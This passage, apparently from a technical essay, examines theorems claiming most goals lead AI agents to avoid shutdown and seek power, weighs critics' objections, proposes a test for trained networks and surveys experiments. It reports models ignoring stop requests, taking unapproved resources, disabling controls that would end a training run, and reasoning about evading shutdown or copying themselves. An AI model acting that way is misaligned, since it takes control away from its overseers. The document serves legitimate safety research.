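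The sign of the weights can matter more than their order. Turner considers an agent trained on the strategy game StarCraft II and rewarded for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, the agent gathers that resource, which requires staying in the game. If all the weights are negative, it throws its resources away and then has no reason to avoid losing. Rearranging the weights doesn't change this, because they all stay negative. A commenter pointed out that an agent starting with a huge stockpile might still attack its opponent so that it could discard the resources without interference. Turner agreed that this could happen in other games, but not in StarCraft II with its normal starting resources.

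Goals can also be too detailed to produce a majority. Suppose they assign a value to every complete history of observations and actions, including actions the agent takes after it has died. In a deterministic environment, a dead agent then has as many possible histories as a living one, so as many goals favour dying as surviving. If the goals ignore the agent's actions, all histories after death look the same, and the majority for survival returns. The first count includes a great many goals that nobody has, such as preferences about which actions the agent takes after death.

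### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, the agent faces a new situation in which one action shuts it down permanently and no other action leads back to a state it visited in training. Its goal gives every state a reward of at least zero. Permuting only the new states' rewards keeps the goal consistent with the training data. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect a recurrent state's reward many times because it can keep returning to that state. If the agent would shut down under the original goal, swapping the two rewards makes it stay on, provided that its discounted number of visits to the recurrent state exceeds 1. If $n$ reachable recurrent states meet this condition, there are $n$ retargetings, and the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in each orbit. For a state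 that the agent reaches in $d$ steps and can then stay in forever, the condition is $\gamma^{d-1} > 1 - \gamma$, which holds for distances of up to 22 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$ and up to 459 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

The paper assumes that training picks one of these goals at random, which amounts to setting $c = 1$ and having the training process choose the goal instead of a user.

Turner objected that trained networks don't behave like this. In one experiment, a network learned to steer a mouse to cheese that was always within a five-by-five block in the top right corner of a maze. In new mazes, the mouse tended to head for that corner and to look for the cheese more strongly once it was there. A goal picked at random from all those that fit the training data would almost never produce this behaviour, because most such goals reward arbitrary squares in the new mazes, such as the one at the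 bottom left. Turner had predicted the behaviour by assuming that networks learn to pursue things that accompanied reward during training.

Krakovna, who co-wrote the paper, conceded that learning a goal from this set is a strong assumption that might not hold. Krakovna also conceded that the set doesn't predict a network's behavior in new situations in general, but argued that it could still predict a tendency to seek power. In Krakovna's view, the motives Turner described are themselves a kind of goal that fits the training data, and an agent with them would probably seek power too, because power helps with so much of what training rewards. Turner accepted that power-seeking follows from the paper's assumptions but still considered those assumptions unlikely to hold.

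The objection would remain even if retargetability were exact, because the paper's theorem already assumes an agent that chooses optimally for its goal. The dispute is about how likely training is to produce each goal. The mouse is good evidence that some goals are far more likely than others, but neither it nor the CoinRun agent's habit shows whether this makes power-seeking more or less common. In a goal-conditioned network the user picks the command, so the objection applies only to how the network responds to unfamiliar commands.

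### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad asks what the theorems, if correct, would show about catastrophe. The argument that AI threatens humanity's existence depends on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that most goals favor avoiding shutdown is a much weaker result. Money helps with nearly anything a person might want, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare.

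Shutdown avoidance mainly explains why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, not why it would try. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021) conjectures, but doesn't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent that wants to keep its options open might have a reason to leave humans in charge of their own affairs, since it would have fewer agents to interact with in a world without them.

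Exact retargetability wouldn't close this gap. If $B$ is the set of outcomes in which a robot stays active, it includes outcomes where the robot tidies the kitchen as well as ones where it seizes the power grid. A theorem about catastrophe would need a $B$ made up only of catastrophic outcomes, and it would have to show that $B$ contains several copies of the set of harmless outcomes, which isn't obviously true.

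In another objection, Thorstad applies the theorem to a case where the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can count sheep and move around freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most goals lead into it. Designers could then remove the threat by telling their agents about Dreamland. If the agent would instead treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, then counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour.

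The second possibility seems right, and describing goals by features already allows for it. Suppose Dreamland has 1,000 states, the rest of the world has 99, and the agent settles in whichever state it likes best. If goals assign values to states, the agent settles in Dreamland under about ten times as many goals as it settles elsewhere. If goals assign values to features instead, and all of Dreamland's states share one feature while the other 99 each have their own, the agent settles outside Dreamland under 99 times as many goals. The theorem's defenders can therefore answer the Dreamland objection, but only by giving up the very large values of $n$ that come from counting states. The objection doesn't depend on whether retargetability is exact or approximate, because Dreamland is an application of the exact theorem.

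Thorstad's objection that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert" amounts to a claim about $c$. Someone who meets an old lady at a street crossing might value helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 rearrangements of these values, 18 make a crime the best choice, but this doesn't show that the person could easily have become a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list produces many more rearrangements but barely changes the risk that the person turns out a criminal, so $c$ grows with $n$.

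Thorstad similarly expects that a superintelligent AI system, even with imperfect training, should learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. The paper's evidence that AI systems understand such things includes a conversation in which GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, but what a model says in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent. Still, the logical point would hold for an exactly retargetable agent, because exactness doesn't make the rearranged goals any more likely. With a goal-conditioned network, $c$ depends on who gives the commands, and a careless or malicious user can supply a goal that good training would never have produced.

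### Random goals and absolute power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* explicitly assumes equal weighting. It studies "random agents", which maximize the expected value of a randomly drawn goal. The distribution of goals must make every rearrangement of a goal equally likely, rule out no region of possible goals, and give probability zero to valuing all outcomes equally. The first condition sets $c$ to 1.

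The paper measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can choose from. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set. In most real choices, however, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. The paper proves that no measure of power can rank all such options in a way that predicts what random agents choose.

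The proof uses an agent's choice between two options, shown here with four outcomes. The first option eliminates one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gives the other three 1/6 each.

| Goal | Expected value of eliminating one outcome | Expected value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
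| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers a better chance of the one good outcome. Permuting the values within either goal doesn't change which option the agent prefers, so even exact retargetability wouldn't determine which option most goals favor. That depends on which kind of goal is more common, and the rarity factor doesn't measure this because it compares goals within a single orbit.

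When one position gives near-absolute power, it doesn't matter how rare any goal is, and this is the best answer to the objections about weighting. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent that maximizes expected value would prefer another position. More generally, suppose the lotteries available from $A$ all lie strictly inside the set available from another position, so that the larger set extends beyond them in every direction. Then every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes chooses the larger set, and no goal favours $A$.

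However, it applies only to agents with a real chance of gaining that much power without giving up too much. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, and an attempt to take control succeeds with probability $r$ and otherwise leads to the worst outcome. The agent tries only if $r$ is greater than the value of leaving things as they are. At $r = 0.9$, it holds back only if that value is at least 0.9, while at $r = 0.1$ it tries only if that value is below 0.1. The paper concludes that instrumental convergence may reveal little about agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want. This would be just as true of exactly retargetable agents. The paper also does not argue that the goals of real AI agents will be random or close to it.

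### Rewards, internal goals and commands

Turner now regrets the thousands of hours spent on the power-seeking work, and has described one post on the theorems as correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. The main reason is that reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that adjusts the network's weights during training, not a goal, and the resulting network need not pursue it. Turner and Tadepalli had already included this warning in a footnote. When a critic argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world is impossibly complex, Turner defended the study of optimal policies, but later called the failure to listen a serious error. In Turner's later view, the theorems are interesting as results about goals that a system represents internally and uses for planning, not about policies that are optimal for a reward function.

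Unlike the other objections, this one would largely disappear if someone showed that a trained network was exactly retargetable. The 2022 theorem needs only a function from goals to choices, so a count over commands remains valid even if the network pursues a different goal from the one commanded, since that difference already affects where the network ends up.

However, the count would not describe the network's internal goals, which may differ from the command. Turner still thinks the theorems are about these internal goals, which are much harder to permute than a command.

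## Measuring retargetability in a trained network

Turner and Tadepalli say that one cannot explicitly evaluate the decision function that a reinforcement learning process defines. A goal-conditioned network is easier to test, because testing each rearranged goal only requires running the network again. An experiment can therefore measure its failure rate, collisions and margins.

### The test, step by step

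Suppose a network steers a robot that can end a run in any of ten places. The network's goal is a list of ten values, one for each place. One place is a dock where the robot switches off. $A$ contains the dock, $B$ contains the other nine places, and $n = 9$. Most goal-conditioned networks accept only a single target, but Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward agents accept such lists.

1. Fix the robot's starting position and the length of a run. Decide in advance which endings belong to $A$ and which to $B$, and record any other ending, such as running out of time between two places, as neither.
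2. Choose ten different values and shuffle them at random to get a goal. Keep shuffling until there are enough goals from the orbit.
3. Run the network 100 times on each goal. The share of runs that end in $B$ minus the share that end in $A$ estimates the goal's margin. Label each goal as favouring $A$, favouring $B$ or too close to call.
4. Take every goal that favours $A$ and swap the dock's value with each of the other nine values in turn. Run the network on the nine new goals. The share of them that don't favour $B$ estimates the failure rate $\delta$.
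5. Take a random sample of the swapped goals that do favour $B$ and apply the nine swaps to each. Because a swap undoes itself, the number of resulting goals that favour $A$ is the number of retargetings that land on the sampled goal.
6. Repeat the estimates separately for familiar and unfamiliar goals, and for short and long plans.

Step 3 gives the orbit's majority, and the later steps help explain it. A network that ignores its goal and always stays active gets a perfect majority in step 3 but leaves no goals to swap in step 4.

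The collision count $k$ in the earlier bound is a maximum, which a sample can only underestimate. An average works too. Let each successful swap count for $1/k$, where $k$ is now the number of successful swaps that land on the same goal. The swaps that reach any one goal then add up to exactly 1, so

$$|O_B| \;\ge\; n(1-\delta)\,\kappa\,|O_A|,$$

where $\kappa$ is the average of $1/k$ over all successful swaps. This bound is at least as strong as the earlier one, and a few goals with many collisions can't ruin it.

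For step 6, one measure of familiarity is the largest difference between any value in the goal and the matching value in the nearest training goal, which is the distance used in the successor-feature guarantee. *General agents contain world models* (2025) provides a precedent for splitting by plan length. It describes a goal-conditioned agent by how far its success rate may fall short of an optimal agent's and by the greatest goal depth for which that limit holds. When estimating $\delta$, the relevant plan length is that of the swapped goal, because the swap often replaces a short trip to the dock with a longer one.

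### How many goals and runs

The orbit of ten different values contains $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ goals, but the sample doesn't have to grow with the orbit. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives the number of random goals that fixes the share favouring $B$ to within 0.05 at 95% confidence:

$$\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 0.05^2} \approx 737.8.$$

So 738 goals are enough for an orbit of any size. With six outcomes, the orbit has only 720 goals, so testing them all takes less work. The table lists other sample sizes, all at 95% confidence.

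| Claim | Sample needed |
|---|---|
| Share of one orbit favouring $B$, to within 0.05 | 738 goals |
| The same share, to within 0.01 | 18,445 goals |
| Shares for six groups at once (two levels of familiarity, three plan lengths), each to within 0.05 | 1,097 goals per group |
| Fewer than 5% of orbits violate the majority | 59 random orbits, all passing |
| Fewer than 1% of orbits violate the majority | 299 random orbits, all passing |

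The first three rows assume that every label is right. If a goal's true margin is $\mu$, the measured margin after $m$ runs has the wrong sign with probability at most $e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. Getting this bound below 1% takes about 100 runs for a margin of 0.3 and about 920 for a margin of 0.1. No number of runs can reliably label an exact tie, so it is safest to report two shares, one with the unclear goals counted for $A$ and one with them counted for $B$. The average probability of $B$ doesn't have this problem, and a single run on each of 738 random goals estimates it to within 0.05.

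The failure rate $\delta$ is harder to estimate. A perfect maximizer goes to the dock for a tenth of the goals in the orbit, so only about 74 of the 738 goals would favour $A$. Swaps that start from the same goal may well succeed or fail together, so the safe sample size is 74 rather than 666, the number of swapped goals. A sample of 74 gives $\delta$ only to within 0.16.

The ratio is also imprecise. If 90% of the sampled goals favour $B$, the true share could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, which would put the ratio between 5.7 and 19.

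The theorem also makes a claim about every orbit, which an average can't confirm. Suppose a researcher draws one random goal from each of many random orbits and finds that 95% favour $B$. This could happen if 95% of the goals in every orbit favour $B$, or if all the goals favour $A$ in one orbit out of twenty and $B$ in the rest. Testing whole orbits, as in the last two rows of the table, limits how common orbits that violate the claim can be, but there are infinitely many orbits, so no finite sample can rule out violations.

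Random values are also unlikely to produce the potentially troublesome orbits described in earlier sections. A tester should add these by hand: nearly equal values, all-negative values, and goals such as "anywhere but position 7". A single orbit with a clear majority for $A$ would refute the general claim.

### Redirecting a maze network from the inside

A well-studied case of redirecting a trained network is a maze-solving mouse that learned to look for cheese in the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the 3.5-million-parameter network that controls the mouse. The network receives the maze as an image, so the position of the cheese acts as the goal. About halfway through the network, they found eleven channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, whose activity peaked where the cheese was. When they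 set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, at a chosen position in one of these channels, to a high value, the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The score for each target square is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network assigned to the actions along the shortest path to that square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 over all squares with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven edited. It was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the mouse's starting corner to the top right, but dropped below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off that route and levelled off at about 0.2. The edits still raised the score above the unedited network's at every distance.

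These scores are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step of a 20-step path had probability 0.695, the mouse would walk the path without a detour in about 0.07% of runs. It might still arrive after detours, so step 3 of the test would require letting each run finish and recording where the mouse stops.

Moving the cheese redirected the mouse better than any edit did. It changes the network's input, as the theorem's permutations do for a goal-conditioned network. An edit bypasses the input, so its result can mislead. It may fail because the researchers missed some of the circuits that track the cheese, and Mini and colleagues conclude that such circuits exist. It may also succeed by putting the network in a state that no input would produce. Edits can't estimate $\delta$ for the commands people give, but they are more relevant to Turner's later view that the theorems are about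 goals a network represents internally.

The internal signal seems to have the same bias as the behaviour. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activity of the eleven channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most likely action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The mouse tended to ignore the substituted cheese position if it was far from the trained corner.

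Without any edits, the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distances, including the one from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Step 6 requires this kind of split by familiarity.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, found channels near the output that signal the mouse to go in a particular direction. When one of them, channel 121, was highly active and the cheese was in the trained corner, the way to the cheese almost always led up. When the channel was highly active but the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time and usually missed the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the share of runs in which the mouse found the cheese from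 40% to 52%. Setting a channel to zero doesn't give the mouse any new ability, so some of its failures on unfamiliar goals must come from habit rather than inability.

Among the experiments here, Brown and Young's (2026) in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* is closest in design to the test. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them to reach a second object in a later stage. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded over 100 episodes how often it reached each object first or reached neither. The agents' choices were quite consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the object chosen more often in 89.73% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of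 training persisted after the second.

That experiment took about 3 million episodes, enough to run steps 2 and 3 on forty orbits. But the agents don't take a goal as an input, so Brown and Young varied the available objects instead, and none of those objects resembles shutdown.

### Shutdown and resource gathering across many tasks

No one appears to have run the full test on a trained network, with permuted goals, a shutdown option and counts over whole orbits. The shares in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* are derived from its assumptions, not measured.

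*The Veto Variable* lists POWERplay, a 2022 toolkit by Harris at Gladstone AI, among the ways to measure power-seeking incentives. The Gladstone simulations compute the power measure of Turner and colleagues for every cell of small gridworlds, with random rewards between 0 and 1. For a short-sighted agent ($\gamma = 0.01$) in a maze, power was highest at junctions and lowest at dead ends, while for a far-sighted one ($\gamma = 0.99$) it peaked in a few central cells. These numbers are the values of states under optimal play and don't describe how trained networks behave, although they could help a tester decide which outcomes belong in $B$.

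*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (updated October 2026) studies trained networks. Its agents collect coins in gridworlds until a fixed shutdown time, and each gridworld has a button that delays shutdown. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.000 on a measure of randomness that is 0 if the agent always picks the same run length and 1 if it picks each length equally often. The score would be the same whether they always pressed the button or never did, so it doesn't show whether most of them delayed shutdown. Giving agents smaller rewards for run lengths they had often chosen before raised the score to about 0.75.

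The same work asked language models whether they would accept lower-quality results for a better chance of a later shutdown. The update reports that earlier results partly reflected the order of the options in the prompt. A preference for whichever option comes first breaks the relabelling rule, so a test on language models should shuffle the order as well as the values.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of shutdown tests. Each of its 63,000 tests inserted a request to stop into a recording of an AI agent at work. The tests covered seven language models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the request and ten points in each recording. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions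 with real developers.

The models therefore stopped in a large majority of cases across these tasks. However, the tasks aren't rearrangements of one another. The models were also told to stop, so the experiment measures obedience to a command and doesn't show what they would do about shutdown if nobody mentioned it.

The results also depended on details that the theorem's idealized agents would ignore. Removing the signature check raised non-compliance on the command-line tasks from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. With the check, Qwen's rate on these tasks was 21.6% for requests early in the recording and 2.9% for requests near the end. A majority measured at one point in a task may not hold at another, so step 1 holds the situation fixed.

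*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested resource gathering as well as shutdown avoidance. Ten models worked on seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving cloud credits from another team without approval or disabling the controls that would end a training run. Each task had eight versions, which differed in factors such as whether the rules allowed the shortcut and whether it was useful. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but stressing the task's importance had no comparable effect.

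So the models took shortcuts mainly when their goal required it, which is some evidence that the behaviour is instrumental. But there were only seven tasks. Even if they were a random sample, the sampling formula would give a margin of error of 0.51 for the share of all such tasks on which a model would take a shortcut.

Measurements can also change during training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter language model, taken from successive points in training. Another model judged whether each answer showed reasoning such as planning to evade shutdown or to copy itself. The share of answers that did was 25.0% after training on example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1% early in the last stage, reinforcement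 learning on automatically checkable problems, and fell to 11.8% by the end. The judge rated text rather than actions, and at the peak a second judge agreed with it on only 55% of the answers.
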